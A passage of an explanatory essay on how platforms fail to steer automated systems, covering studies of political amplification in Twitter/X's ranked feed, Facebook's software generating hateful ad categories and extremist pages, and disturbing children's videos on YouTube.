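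They then asked whether political leaning still mattered among accounts that were otherwise alike. Suppose there are 100 right-leaning and 100 left-leaning accounts, and ranking gives each account that stirs up conflict ten extra viewers and the others none. If 60 of the right-leaning accounts and 40 of the left-leaning ones stir up conflict, the right gains an average of six viewers per account and the left four. But a right-leaning account gains as many viewers as a left-leaning account that behaves the same way. Statisticians call this kind of comparison "controlling for" behaviour.

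Efstratiou and colleagues studied 2,667 accounts, controlling for follower count, verification type, use of links and pictures, how political and how agitating the posts were, and whether Musk had replied to or reposted the account since buying Twitter. With these controls, the gain for right-leaning accounts disappeared. Accounts with more agitating posts gained viewers, and so did accounts that Musk had interacted with. Official business and government accounts lost viewers, as did accounts that posted many links.

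The feed rewarded agitating posts, which made up an average of 30% of a right-leaning account's posts, compared with 22% for a left-leaning account and 12% for a neutral one. Musk had interacted with 99 right-leaning accounts, about twice the 48 expected if he had ignored politics, and with 28 left-leaning ones, about half the expected number.

But with the controls, left-leaning accounts still lost viewers compared with neutral ones, while right-leaning accounts were level with neutral ones. The measured behaviour therefore does not fully explain the right's advantage over the left.

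Controlling for Musk's attention also needs care. If he gives more of it to the right, and his attention brings viewers, then it is one of the ways politics affects who is seen. Or he may have replied to accounts because the ranked feed had already shown them to him. The study can't settle this because it was observational. A language model classified which posts were agitating, and its labels agreed only moderately well with one researcher's on a sample of 200. Together, all the measures accounted for about a quarter of the variation in how many viewers accounts gained or lost.

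The results also can't simply be applied to 2020. Musk did not own Twitter then, the data covered a different range of countries, and ranking helped legislators, whereas it hurt government accounts in the 2023 data. The older skew may therefore have had other causes.

Twitter's statement attributed the effect to some combination of the platform and its users, and some researchers have tried to model the two separately. In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) modeled which posts a user sees and, in a separate stage, whether the user reposts them. They fitted the model to Italian political and news posts from 2018 to 2022. It described each month's reposts better than repeating the previous month's did, except in March 2020, when the pandemic reached Italy. When they simulated a chronological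 feed, users spread their attention over more accounts and audiences became less divided.

The American data suggest the opposite about division, since people with the same politics saw more of the same accounts in the chronological feed than in the ranked one. The Italian model measures which accounts people repost and the American study measures which they see, so both may be right. But neither measured what causes one party to gain more than another.

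### Musk's own posts

In February 2023 journalists reported that Twitter's engineers had boosted Musk's posts on his instructions. The 2023 data come from the same month. Of the 376 participants, 94 saw Musk's account in the chronological feed and 179, nearly half, saw it in the ranked feed. The American president's account, the second most widely seen in both feeds, was seen by 74 participants in the chronological feed and 68 in the ranked feed.

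These figures are consistent with a deliberate boost, but they don't prove one. The increase from 94 to 179 is about 90%, which is smaller than the Canadian Conservatives' increase in 2020, and nobody has suggested that an engineer arranged that one. Musk's was also the account that most participants followed, and a system that ranks posts by the reactions they are likely to get would probably favour someone so famous and provocative anyway. The code Twitter published on 31 March 2023 contained a marker for Musk's posts, along with markers for Democrats and Republicans. Efstratiou and colleagues think these were probably for testing and monitoring. If so, the company had begun to watch how its changes affected each party, which it had apparently not done before 2020.

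If the reports are accurate, they show that Twitter could steer its feed in at least one respect. Engineers can multiply a single account's score without understanding why the learned model scores other accounts as it does. Such a multiplier resembles the order limit that Knight Capital lacked, because both act on a program's output without changing how the program produces it.

In principle, Twitter could have used the same method to close the gap between parties. Showing Canada's Liberals to about 1.9 times as many people as the ranked feed did would have given them the same ratio as the Conservatives. But this would have been preferential treatment by design, which Twitter had called problematic. It would also have rewarded or punished parties for differences that might have come from their own posts. The adjustment would have made the two numbers match without showing that the feed had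 become any fairer, and Twitter could not know whether the gap needed correcting until it had explained it.

### Switching the ranked feed on and off

After the 2021 study measured what people saw, a later experiment tested whether it changed what they thought. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, published in *Nature*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recruited American users of X in the summer of 2023 without the company's help. Users could then choose between a chronological and a ranked feed. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the two and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had previously used the chronological feed and 3,759 the ranked one, which made two experiments, one on switching ranking on and another on switching it off.

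The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between people who switched and people who kept their old feed.

| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Does not view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively | +7.4 | −0.8 |
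| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

The differences in the first column are larger than chance would easily produce. Those in the second column are not, although that experiment had three times as many participants and so a better chance of detecting an effect. Neither switch changed which party people supported or how much they disliked the other side. The shift in opinions came mostly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved.

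The researchers collected the first 100 posts in each feed from several hundred participants. Conservative posts made up about 17% of the ranked feed and 15% of the chronological one, while liberal posts made up about a third of each. The feeds differed more in who was posting. Posts by news organisations appeared 58% less often in the ranked feed, and posts by political activists 27% more often.

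People who switched to the ranked feed began to follow conservative activists it had shown them, and those accounts would then appear in their chronological feed too. The researchers compared what the two groups' chronological feeds would have contained at the end of the experiment, and found about 60% more posts by conservative accounts among those who had used the ranked feed. Turning ranking off doesn't remove the accounts people followed while it was on, which helps to explain why opinions did not move back.

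This finding also affects how to interpret the Facebook research from the 2020 election, in which replacing the ranked feed with a chronological one had no detectable effect on people's opinions. The participants had already been using Facebook's ranked feed, just as everyone in the second column had been using X's. If X's result carries over to Facebook, the experiment could not have detected any effect ranking had already had on them.

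It also makes Twitter's old control group look more valuable. Its members had never had the ranked feed, so it had not influenced whom they followed. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that their chronological feeds lacked this advantage, because their participants had chosen whom to follow partly from what the ranked feed showed them.

The main weakness of the *Nature* experiment is that people who had chosen the chronological feed differed from the rest. They were older and better educated, and used X more for news. The results held when Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences, but people who switch off a default setting may also differ in ways that no survey recorded, such as wanting more control over what they see or reacting more to a new feed. The researchers also had to rely on most participants' word that they had kept to the assigned feed, and X could have changed its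 ranking during the experiment without telling anyone. The researchers note that the effects depend on the platform, the period and the owner's preferences.

That last point makes it harder to judge whether X is steering well. In 2021, Twitter said it wanted to reduce any unfair effect, so an unexplained advantage for the right was at least a possible failure. Musk endorsed Trump in July 2024, about a year after the experiment. Nothing published shows that he asked for a feed that favoured conservatives, and the skew predates his ownership. But an effect that the company's owner welcomes isn't a failure of steering, and outsiders don't know whether Musk would want to correct this one.

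### What X has published since

X has published far more of its code than other large platforms, but the code alone may not be enough to find the cause of the amplification. Many people tried to interpret the first release, in March 2023. Bekavac and Mayer recount that one analyst, Messing, soon reported that a reply could earn as many points as 150 likes if the poster responded to it. He cautioned that outsiders could not explain the ranking from the code without the underlying model and data.

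In 2025 X added about 65,000 lines of code in a single update and brought Grok, a language model made by Musk's company xAI, into moderation, labelling and ranking. Bekavac and Mayer sorted the parts of this version by how much an outsider could learn from them. An outsider can reconstruct some parts completely, such as the formula that puts users' reputation scores on a scale from 0 to 100. For others, the code shows the rule but not the value in use. For example, it multiplies the scores of posts from accounts a user does not follow by 0.75, unless X has set a different number elsewhere. Other parts appear only as a request to a system outside the release, such as the step that attaches Grok's labels to each post, or only as a name, such as a list of "evergreen" posts. The parts that decide which posts to filter out and how to rank the rest fall into these last two groups, so an outsider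 can see that a decision happens but not how.

The code can still show whether its published part contains an explicit rule that adds points to one party's posts. It would not reveal a preference that the model learned from users' behaviour, which the studies of anger and agitation suggest is more likely.

Li and Gao searched for a cause by simulating a ranker and changing only how it combined its predictions, so any difference in the results had to come from that step. They traced part of the advantage of unreliable sources to the ranker's use of a simple sum, in which enough predicted likes can make up for a lack of predicted replies. Among posts with equal total engagement in their data, replies made up 33% of reactions to posts linking to unreliable sources and 46% for reliable ones. Nobody has published a similar test for political parties. It would need a reliable way to label posts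 by party and a copy of the ranker good enough to reproduce the skew before anyone tried to remove it.

On 10 January 2026, Musk promised to publish a new version of the code within seven days and every four weeks after that, with notes on the changes, as PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported. X released the code on 20 January, then published a major update on 15 May, nearly four months later, and ranking weights in August. According to xAI's *x algorithm*, the document that accompanies the code, a model based on Grok now ranks posts by what it has learned from each user's past engagement.

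These releases make it easier to see what X has built, but they do not answer the question from 2021. That would take X's own comparisons between groups of users, such as the ratio for each party before and after a change in the weights. The published code doesn't include those results, so X would have to release them separately.

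## Output that nobody reviewed: Facebook's automatic ad categories and pages

Besides ranking posts, as Twitter's feed did, Facebook's software created new items, including audiences that advertisers could buy, pages for businesses that had never asked for one, and short videos celebrating a user's year. An engineer writes a single rule, such as "when a user names an employer that has no page, create the page", and the software applies it to every entry users supply. The engineer can test the rule on a few hundred examples, but the item that later embarrasses the company may be one that nobody reviewed.

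A company's usual monitoring does little to catch unreviewed output, because an ad category containing one person barely changes the figures that staff watch. Journalists, campaigners and a musician trying to sell concert tickets alerted Facebook to what its software had made.

### From a profile entry to an audience

In 2017, Facebook users could type whatever they liked into the profile boxes for school, field of study, employer and job title. Software turned the entries into targeting options, which are groups that advertisers can pay to reach. If enough people entered "nurse" as their job, a shop selling uniforms could show them its ads. The shop's owner typed a few letters into Facebook's ad-buying tool, picked from the options it suggested and saw how many people each one contained. If the total was too small, the tool suggested more options to add.

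Facebook did not require anyone to review an ad category before advertisers could choose it. Some users had entered "Jew hater" as their field of study, and the software made it a category as it would any other subject.

In September 2017, reporters at ProPublica, a non-profit American newsroom, followed up a tip and found that Facebook's ad tool offered the category "Jew hater", which held 2,274 people. That was too few for Facebook to sell on its own, so the tool suggested adding people interested in the "Second Amendment", the American right to bear arms, which would have brought the audience to 119,000. The reporters instead added "How to burn Jews" (2 people), "History of 'why jews ruin the world'" (1) and "Hitler did nothing wrong" (15). Together, the four categories held the "almost 2,300 people" reported in headlines, but the audience was still too small. The reporters then added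 people who had listed the SS or the Nazi Party as their employer, and finally the 194,600 people interested in the National Democratic Party of Germany, a far-right party.

ProPublica paid $30 for three ads promoting its own articles and posts. Facebook approved them all within 15 minutes, and they reached 5,897 people. Few of those people can have been self-described Jew haters, because the four categories supplied only about 1% of the first ad's potential audience. The test shows that Facebook would sell ads aimed at these categories, but not that antisemites had been buying them. Facebook said that use of these audiences was "not common or widespread", but it never identified the advertisers.

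On the approval screens, Facebook had replaced "Jew hater" with the Polish word for antisemitism. Some part of its software had apparently already matched the phrase to a topic that a filter could have caught.

### Three million terms

Facebook first deleted the categories that ProPublica had reported. The magazine Slate then found others, including "Kill Muslim Radicals" and "Ku-Klux-Klan", according to ProPublica, and Facebook stopped advertisers from using any of the self-reported fields. *Facebook Tweaks Ad Targeting Process in Light of Anti-Semitic Category Controversy* (Vanian, 2017) described this removal as temporary.

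When Facebook switched off the list, it removed more than 3 million terms, according to *Self-Reported Targeting* (Dunn, 2017), a notice to developers on its website. After a manual review, it restored about 5,000 of the most commonly used, such as "nurse" and "student". ProPublica had tried to collect Facebook's ad categories in 2016 and gathered 29,000, including "Hungarian sausages" but nothing antisemitic. It had either seen only a small part of the list or looked before the antisemitic entries appeared.

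Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer, explained the failure in a post that MarTech's *Facebook will add ‘more human review’ of ad-targeting options* printed in full. People used the ad-targeting terms so rarely, she wrote, that Facebook did not discover them until ProPublica pointed them out. She added that the company had never "intended or anticipated" such a use of the feature, "and we did not find it ourselves". In terms of steering capacity, she was admitting that Facebook had neither foreseen the effect nor detected it.

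Her explanation also shows what was wrong with the monitoring. Staff who look for problems among the options that advertisers use most will repeatedly check common ones such as "nurse" but miss rarely used ones such as "How to burn Jews". Facebook promised to have people review new targeting options before advertisers saw them, and to create a programme for reporting abuses of its ads.

### The categories that came back

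Just over a year later, days after a gunman killed eleven people at a synagogue in Pittsburgh, the news site The Intercept bought ads aimed at people interested in "white genocide conspiracy theory". Facebook estimated the audience at 168,000 people who had expressed an interest in the theory or liked related pages, according to an extract in Memex's blog post *How Facebook’s advertising machine enables ‘custom audiences’ that include anti-semites*. About 157,000 of them lived outside the United States, mostly in Africa and Asia, and Privacy International's *Facebook allows advertisers to target "white genocide conspiracy theory"* noted that nobody knew how many were bots. Facebook deleted the category and apologised. It also cancelled ads, according to Euronews' *Facebook apologises for letting advertisers target “white supremacists” on its platform* (2018).

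In early 2019 a Los Angeles musician tried to promote a concert by his punk group and a black metal band. He typed "black metal" into the ad tool, which suggested that he also pay to reach fans of "National Socialist black metal". He complained, Facebook removed the category, and he told the local newspaper. The Los Angeles Times' *Facebook decided which users are interested in Nazis* (2019) then found ad audiences of people labeled as interested in Heinrich Himmler, who ran the SS, and Josef Mengele, who experimented on prisoners at Auschwitz. The newspaper's test ads reached 4,153 people in 24 hours for $25. Facebook said its software had generated the categories from what users did, such as liking or commenting on ads or joining groups. It agreed to remove many of the categories.

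The Markup revealed the biggest category in April 2020, while Mark Zuckerberg was promising to fight false claims about Covid-19. *Want to Find a Misinformed Public?* reported that advertisers could reach 78 million people whom Facebook considered interested in "pseudoscience". The Markup asked Facebook about the category on a Monday, and the company had removed it by Wednesday evening. Facebook also paused some other interest categories while it evaluated its list, according to The Express Tribune's *Facebook gets rid of 'pseudoscience' ad-targeting category*.

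| Year | Category | How people got into it | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | "Jew hater" and three similar ones | They typed the phrase as a field of study | almost 2,300 |
| 2018 | "White genocide conspiracy theory" | They showed an interest or liked related pages | 168,000 |
| 2019 | Josef Mengele | They liked or commented on ads, or joined certain groups | 117,150, later 127,010 |
| 2019 | Heinrich Himmler | The same | nearly 95,000 |
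| 2020 | "Pseudoscience" | Facebook assigned them the interest | more than 78 million |

Only the 2017 categories came from what users typed in their profiles. The later ones came from interests that Facebook's software inferred, so disabling the profile fields did not affect them. Facebook had fixed only the source of the categories that the reporters happened to use, much as Knight Capital dealt with the leftover test data of 2011 and left its other systems alone.

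Human approval did not prevent the repeats either. In 2018 a Facebook spokesman said that people approved any newly added interests, according to The Daily Beast's *Facebook Allowed Advertisers to Target ‘White Genocide’ Enthusiasts*. Either someone had approved "white genocide" or it was older than the rule. Age certainly explains why a check on new interests missed "pseudoscience", which was already among the interests ProPublica collected in 2016. ProPublica's list also contained "Vaccine controversies" and two conspiracy theories, all of which had disappeared from the ad tool by 2020. Somebody or something had apparently removed them and left "pseudoscience" in place.

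As a second check, a separate Facebook team reviewed each ad. But the team looked at the ad's content, and the Los Angeles Times' test ads showed only the newspaper's logo or the word "test". That content was harmless, and the audience was already on the approved list.

Some of these labels are also hard to judge. A publisher of history books might reasonably want readers interested in Goebbels, and Facebook said that the few ads bought for the Nazi categories had linked to historical content. A magazine for sceptics might want the pseudoscience audience. The Markup's reporter saw an ad for a hat that supposedly blocks phone radiation, and Facebook explained that the hat's maker wanted to reach people interested in pseudoscience. The maker said that Facebook, not he, had chosen the category. If he was right, Facebook's software had both created the category and selected it for his ad.

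### Pages and videos that Facebook made

Facebook's software also creates a page when someone lists a job, interest or place on their profile that doesn't have one. This is convenient for a doughnut shop, since customers can find and "like" its page before the owner knows it exists. Katie Paul of the Tech Transparency Project, a campaigning research group in Washington, gave a commercial reason for the practice in Tech Policy Press' *Facebook's White Supremacist Problem*. She said Facebook wants the entry to link to something so that it can see what people click on.

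The software made a page for Pen1 Death Squad, a white supremacist gang, in the same way, after a user called himself a "soldier" there. It could also fill a page with material from Wikipedia. A page for al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen opened with a photograph of the American warship that the group had bombed in 2000, killing 17 sailors.

The public learned of these pages in May 2019 from an Associated Press investigation, which CBS News republished as *Facebook auto-generates celebratory videos with extremist images*. The investigation described a complaint that an anonymous whistleblower had filed with the SEC in January. The complaint also covered videos that Facebook's software assembled from a year of a user's posts. One opened with jihadi flags, went on to antisemitic verses and a burning American flag, and ended with the message "Thanks for being here, from Facebook".

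The whistleblower's team followed more than 3,000 people connected with terrorist groups on Facebook from August to December 2018. Whistleblower Network News' *NWC’s Whistleblower Files Petition To Sanction Facebook For Terror and Hate Content* (2019), an opinion piece from the complainant's side, says that less than 30% of their material was gone by the end of that period. Among the 317 who displayed terrorist symbols, the figure was 38%. The sample leaves out whatever Facebook removed before the researchers started looking, so a full count would probably show a higher removal rate.

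Facebook often cited a figure of 99% for such content. That figure is the share of *removed* material that Facebook's software flagged before any user saw it, so it doesn't contradict the complaint. If there are 1,000 banned posts and Facebook removes 380, 376 of which its software found first, the company can truthfully claim 99% while 620 posts are still up.

On 25 June, more than six weeks after the investigation, Facebook removed many of the pages named in it. One of the company's executives was due to testify before Congress the next day. The complainant filed a supplement that September, and National Whistleblower Center's *New Whistleblower Report Shows How Facebook, Contrary to Assurances, is Creating Extremist* (2019) reported that about 191 automatic pages for Islamic State were still active, including one titled "I love Islamic state".

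Facebook replied that its priority was content posted by people. It pointed out that users can't comment or post on automatic pages, and said it removed any that broke its rules but could not catch every one. *Facebook still auto-generates Islamic State and al-Qaida pages* (Butler and Ortutay, 2019) reports this reply and the main objection to it, that users can still "like" such a page, which gives recruiters a list of sympathisers. The researchers examined 63 accounts that liked an automatic page for a Syrian militant group and matched 31 of them to real people in Syria. This shows that people could be identified through the page, but not that a recruiter ever used it.

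The reply also leaves out the difference that matters most for steering, which is that Facebook could choose whether to create a page but can't choose what its users write.

### Counting the pages

The most systematic counts come from the Tech Transparency Project. In May 2020 it searched Facebook for the names of 221 white supremacist organisations listed by two American anti-hate groups, the Southern Poverty Law Center and the Anti-Defamation League. Its report, *White Supremacist Groups Are Thriving on Facebook*, found that 113 of the organisations had a presence there, with 153 pages and four groups in total. Users had created 52 of the pages, and Facebook's software had created the other 101. Facebook then removed all but two of those 101.

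The company also told journalists that it decided for itself which organisations were hate groups. So for the next count the researchers added Facebook's list of banned organisations, which The Intercept had published in 2021. The Tech Transparency Project's *Facebook Profits from White Supremacist Groups*, published in August 2022, reported that 84 of 226 groups had a presence on Facebook as of that June, and that Facebook's software had created 24 of their 119 pages. More than half of the 24 were for groups on Facebook's own list.

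The two counts are not directly comparable, because they used different lists of groups and Facebook had deleted nearly everything the first one found before the second count. The drop of three quarters shows that Facebook can delete pages when someone gives it a list, but it is weak evidence of how often the software was still making them. The 2020 clean-up missed a page for the Aryan Brotherhood, a prison gang, that had existed since March 2010 and collected more than 3,200 likes. On 6 January 2021, the day some members of the far-right Proud Boys joined the attack on the Capitol, the software created a page for the group, which Facebook had banned in 2018. It created another in March.

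A spokesperson said in 2022 that the company was "working to fix an auto generation issue" that had affected a small number of pages, according to The Day's *Facebook bans hate speech but still makes money from white supremacists*. A month later a senator showed Chris Cox, Facebook's chief product officer, an image of an Aryan Brotherhood page. "Senator, respectfully, we wouldn't have put this page up ourselves," Cox answered. The Tech Transparency Project's *Facebook Creates Pages for Terrorists and Extremists* pointed out that Facebook's own software had created it. The exchange took place more than three years after the whistleblower's complaint became public.

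The 2022 count appears to be the latest of its kind, and outsiders would find it harder to repeat. Facebook used to label automatic pages as unofficial, but after a 2020 redesign only people who were logged out saw the label. This may have been an accident. A help page that explained the practice also disappeared sometime after January 2020. Facebook depended on outsiders to find these pages, and it had made that harder for them.

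### How many reviewers it would take

Facebook has not published how fast its software creates categories, pages or videos, but the arithmetic is simple enough to try with assumed rates:

reviewers needed = items per year × seconds per item ÷ seconds one reviewer works per year

A reviewer who spends six hours a day on the task for 220 days a year works 1,320 hours. That is enough to review 158,400 items at 30 seconds each, or 15,840 at five minutes each, which allows time to look up an unfamiliar name.

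The table assumes that the 3 million profile terms built up evenly over five years, that one Facebook user in 10,000 causes a new page on any given day, and that each user gets one video a year. Facebook had 2.4 billion users in 2019.

| Item | New items per year | Reviewers at 30 seconds | Reviewers at 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile terms for ads | 600,000 | 4 | 38 |
| Automatic pages | 88 million | 553 | 5,530 |
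| Yearly videos | 2.4 billion | 15,150 | 151,500 |

Facebook employed 30,000 people in safety and security in 2019. Reviewing every video before its user saw it would have occupied half of them even at 30 seconds per video, so it was never realistic. Reviewing the pages would have been expensive. A few dozen people working quickly could have read every ad term, even if the assumed rate is ten times too low, but Facebook had not assigned anyone to do so.

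Facebook's advertising revenue in 2018 was $55 billion, and the Los Angeles Times attributed its profit margins of over 40% to a high degree of automation. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, who advised a group campaigning against extremist messaging, told the Associated Press that the company lacked the motivation to fix the problem because doing so would be expensive. He had a point about the pages and videos, but reviewing the ad categories would have cost very little, so neglect explains that failure better than thrift. No published document shows a manager considering the cost of such a review and rejecting it, whereas Anna Stepanov's memo shows a decision of that kind about the feed.

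### Filters, approval or less generation

Facebook did use filters. By 2019 its ad tool returned nothing for "Nazi", "Hitler" or "Holocaust", but it accepted "Himmler". A list of banned words will always miss some of the terms people try, and it also blocks innocent uses, such as a Holocaust museum advertising for visitors. Adding a single word can also defeat a filter. In 2022 a Facebook search for "Daily Stormer", a neo-Nazi website, produced a link to an anti-hate organisation, but a search for "the Daily Stormer" did not.

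For the pages, however, a crude filter that compared each new page's name with Facebook's own list of banned organisations might alone have stopped more than half of the 24 pages found in 2022. Facebook also removed a network of accounts tied to VDARE, an anti-immigration website, and blocked links to the site for breaking its rules, yet VDARE's automatically generated page stayed up with the blocked link on it. Like Knight, whose monitoring screen was not connected to its order router, Facebook had the information but had not connected it to the part of the system that acted.

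A reviewer would easily have caught "How to burn Jews" before publication. Review works less well when offensive terms are rare. If one term in 10,000 is hateful, a reviewer reading 720 a day meets one about every 14 working days, and by then may be approving terms without much thought. Approving single terms also can't cover the combinations that the ad tool proposes. The 5,000 terms that Facebook restored in 2017 can form about 12.5 million pairs. Categories can change after approval, too. The Mengele category grew by 8% while the Los Angeles Times was reporting on it.

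Generating fewer items looks like the best of these remedies, at least where each item is worth little. An option that only one person has typed is of no use to an honest advertiser. Requiring that at least 5,000 people had entered a term would have excluded every hateful profile entry that ProPublica used, without anyone having to judge what the words meant. Facebook's decision to restore only the most common terms had much the same effect, and none of the categories that journalists reported in the next three years came from profile entries. A size rule would have done less about the interests that Facebook inferred. It would have excluded the audience of 2,120 people that the Los Angeles Times found for Skrewdriver, a neo-Nazi punk band. But most of the other audiences that journalists reported had tens of thousands of people or more, and Facebook would still have needed reviewers for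 those.

Facebook could have applied a similar rule to pages, leaving an employer's name as plain text on a profile until the business itself asked for a page. Facebook would have lost some information about what people click on, and some businesses would have gone without a page for longer. The Tech Transparency Project found no other major platform that generated pages in this way.

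## Producers who adapt to the system: disturbing children's videos on YouTube

Facebook's own software generated the pages that embarrassed the company, so Facebook could have made it generate fewer. YouTube, which Google owns, makes almost none of the videos it recommends. Outsiders upload them, and many earn a share of the ad revenue, which gives them a financial incentive to find out what the recommender system favours and make more of it.

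Producers' adaptation limits what a correction can achieve. Suppose a video site learns that cartoons about injections frighten toddlers, and it stops recommending children's videos with "injection" in the title. Views of frightening cartoons fall in the first week. By the third week, producers have noticed and brought the same cartoons back under "doctor visit", along with some new ones about spiders. The engineers understood the fault and their fix worked as intended, yet toddlers see as many frightening videos as before. A test on 1% of users would have been too small to provoke this reaction, as were Facebook's trials before its 2018 feed change.

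Producers can adapt without understanding the algorithm. If a thousand of them each try something different, those whose videos happen to suit the ranking earn money and make more videos, while the others copy them or give up. After a few rounds, the site fills with videos that look as if experts on ranking had designed them.

A rough formula shows how much a site has to catch before this stops paying:

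profit = successful videos × income from each × (1 − share the site stops in time) − videos made × cost of each

Suppose a producer makes 200 cartoons at $2 each, and one catches on and earns $1,000. If the site stops nothing, the producer makes a $600 profit. For the producer to lose money on average, the site must stop more than 60% of such successes before they earn anything.

### What small children were watching in 2017

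BBC News' *The disturbing YouTube videos that are tricking children* (March 2017) described a three-year-old who thought she was watching the British cartoon *Peppa Pig*. In the video, a dentist with a huge syringe pulls out Peppa's teeth while she screams. The BBC found hundreds of similar videos. One channel, which had more than 5 billion views, included a video titled "BLOODY ELSA: Frozen Elsa's Arm is Broken by Spiderman". The affair later became known as Elsagate, after the princess in the Disney film *Frozen*.

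The videos became a scandal that November. NPR (2017) recounts a New York Times report about a mother who found her three-year-old son watching a video with "Suicide" in its title, in which characters from the cartoon PAW Patrol died. He was using YouTube Kids, a separate app that YouTube recommends to parents as the safer choice. The app had more than 11 million weekly viewers, according to Business Insider's *YouTube is reportedly pointing kids to thousands of disturbing, violent, and inappropriate*. Phenomenal World's *A DOLL POSSESSED BY A DEMON* quotes a passage of the Times report in which other parents reported videos of Spider-Man urinating on Elsa and of cartoon characters in a strip club.

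Two days after the Times report, the writer and artist James Bridle published *Something Is Wrong On the Internet* (2017), an essay explaining how such videos reached children. Bridle pointed out that parents can trust a Peppa Pig programme on television because the company that owns the character made it, whereas anyone can upload a video of a similar-looking pig to YouTube.

Producers then fill the title with words that children and parents search for. One title that Bridle found ended "Kids Learn Colors Finger Family 2017 Nursery Rhymes". "Finger Family" is a nursery song with at least 17 million versions on the site. Each extra phrase gives the video another chance to appear in a search or in the list of suggestions beside a similar video. A toddler who can't read presses one of the pictures in that list, or autoplay starts the next video. The producer and Google both earn money from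 the ads that run with each video.

Producers also join many nursery rhymes into compilations more than an hour long, which makes sense on a site that ranks by expected viewing time. The video with the long title ranked high in Bridle's search results in a private browser window, even though its channel had only 170 subscribers.

That was a single search, and the view counts are also unreliable. Bridle thought that bots, programs that pose as users, made, watched and commented on many of these videos. Nobody outside YouTube could say how many of the 5 billion views came from children.

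### Mischief, cheap production and parody

Some of the people behind the videos wanted to shock. NPR describes what may have been a related prank that November, when YouTube's search bar completed "how to have" with a phrase about sex with children. BuzzFeed suggested that trolls could have caused this by typing the phrase often enough. Taking away ad income does little to stop people who do this for fun.

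Other producers wanted money and didn't much care what was in their videos. They combined stock animations, songs and lists of popular words in new ways, sometimes several times a week, and a few of the results were horrible. Bridle compares these videos to the T-shirts once listed on Amazon with slogans such as "Keep Calm and Knife Her", which someone had created by pairing a list of verbs with a list of pronouns without checking either list. These producers would probably drop the frightening scenes if the scenes stopped making money.

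Parodies differ because an adult may enjoy a cartoon pig with a gun, and the harm comes when YouTube shows it to a toddler. Keeping parodies away from children would be enough, and deleting them would remove legitimate jokes. Sonia Livingstone, a psychologist at the London School of Economics, made this argument to the BBC, saying she didn't want to police such material "for the whole world".

A few channels fit none of these descriptions. Toy Freaks showed a father with his two real daughters, who were sometimes vomiting or in pain. A filter that kept the videos from young viewers would not have protected the girls.

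Some videos also fit more than one category. Bridle describes a Peppa video that begins like a troll's parody and turns into the automatic colour-learning routine found in thousands of other videos, and he could not tell who had made it. The BBC asked several producers for interviews and got no answer. It is therefore unknown how much of the problem came from each motive, which makes it hard to predict how much any one remedy would achieve.

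### A simulated toddler

*Disturbed YouTube for Kids* (Papadamou, Papasavva and colleagues, 2019) is the main attempt to measure how easily a small child could come across such videos. The researchers started with about 12,000 videos. Some came from search phrases and channels that Reddit users had linked to Elsagate, and others came from searches for ordinary cartoons, from a random sample and from lists of popular videos. They then collected about 845,000 more by following YouTube's top ten recommendations for up to three steps.

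Two of the researchers and one of 76 students then judged each of about 5,000 videos. They called a video "disturbing" if it targeted children aged one to five but contained things like sexual hints, violence or frightening scenes. After they dropped the videos on which all three judges disagreed, 4,797 remained, and 929 of those were disturbing. Even judges who looked closely agreed only moderately on what was unsuitable.

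The researchers used these videos to train a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. Its inputs were the title, the uploader's tags, the thumbnail (the still picture that advertises a video) and statistics such as views and likes. It sorted videos into four categories with 64% accuracy using all of these inputs and 63.6% using the thumbnail alone. The other inputs therefore added almost nothing, as one would expect if the producers of disturbing videos copy the titles and tags of harmless ones.

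Sorting videos into just "appropriate" and "inappropriate" raised accuracy to 84.3%, but labeling every video appropriate would have been 71.9% accurate.

The researchers then simulated a toddler browsing YouTube. Their program searched for a phrase, opened one of the first ten results at random, opened one of that video's recommendations at random, and continued this way for ten steps. It did this 100 times for each phrase. The classifier labeled at least one video inappropriate in 1.3% of the random walks that started from ordinary children's phrases and in 3.5% of those that started from Elsagate phrases with the indecent words removed.

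The paper's summary says that children are "likely" to come across disturbing videos, which is too strong for a single session. But if a child takes one such walk every day for a month, the chance of coming across at least one is about 32% at the lower rate and 66% at the higher one, assuming the days are independent. Real children often rewatch videos, so their chances would vary a lot.

The rates may also be much too low. The classifier passed 176,619 videos as not disturbing during the walks, but the researchers checked 300 of these by hand and found that 1.6% were disturbing. At that rate, it missed about 2,800 disturbing videos, while it caught fewer than 300. The check found only about five disturbing videos, so the true figure could easily be half or double. Some of the walks also began with indecent phrases. Still, the classifier probably missed several disturbing videos for each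 one it caught.

The study doesn't show that YouTube's recommender favoured disturbing videos. Most of the inappropriate ones appeared at the first hop. For phrases about Peppa Pig, 2.3% of walks had reached one by the first hop and only another 0.6% reached one later, so the recommendations did not lead the simulated toddler steadily towards worse material. Measuring the recommender's own effect would require a comparison without it, like Twitter's control group. A real child also chooses by what looks fun, and nobody knows whether that makes a bad encounter more or less likely. The walks took place on the main site because YouTube gave outsiders no way to collect videos from YouTube Kids, so they are not direct evidence about the app.

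### What stayed online

By May 2019, 20.5% of the disturbing videos in the sample had gone offline, compared with 9.65% of the suitable ones, which suggests that part of the loss was ordinary turnover. About three quarters of the disturbing videos were still up without an age limit. They had been online for 942 days on average, so a typical one was uploaded in October 2016, more than a year before YouTube's big clean-up. The researchers collected the sample around the end of 2018, after the clean-up, so it includes only videos that survived and can't be used to estimate how many YouTube had caught.

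Later work also found that removal was slow. *YouTubers Not madeForKids* (2022) studied the channels behind the same labelled videos and found that some of the disturbing videos were still available in May 2022. Because it reuses the earlier sample, it doesn't independently check how common such videos were. HuffPost UK's *Why Are There Fake Cartoons On YouTube* describes parents complaining about fake cartoons again after the 2017 reports, when a mother's warning spread on social media.

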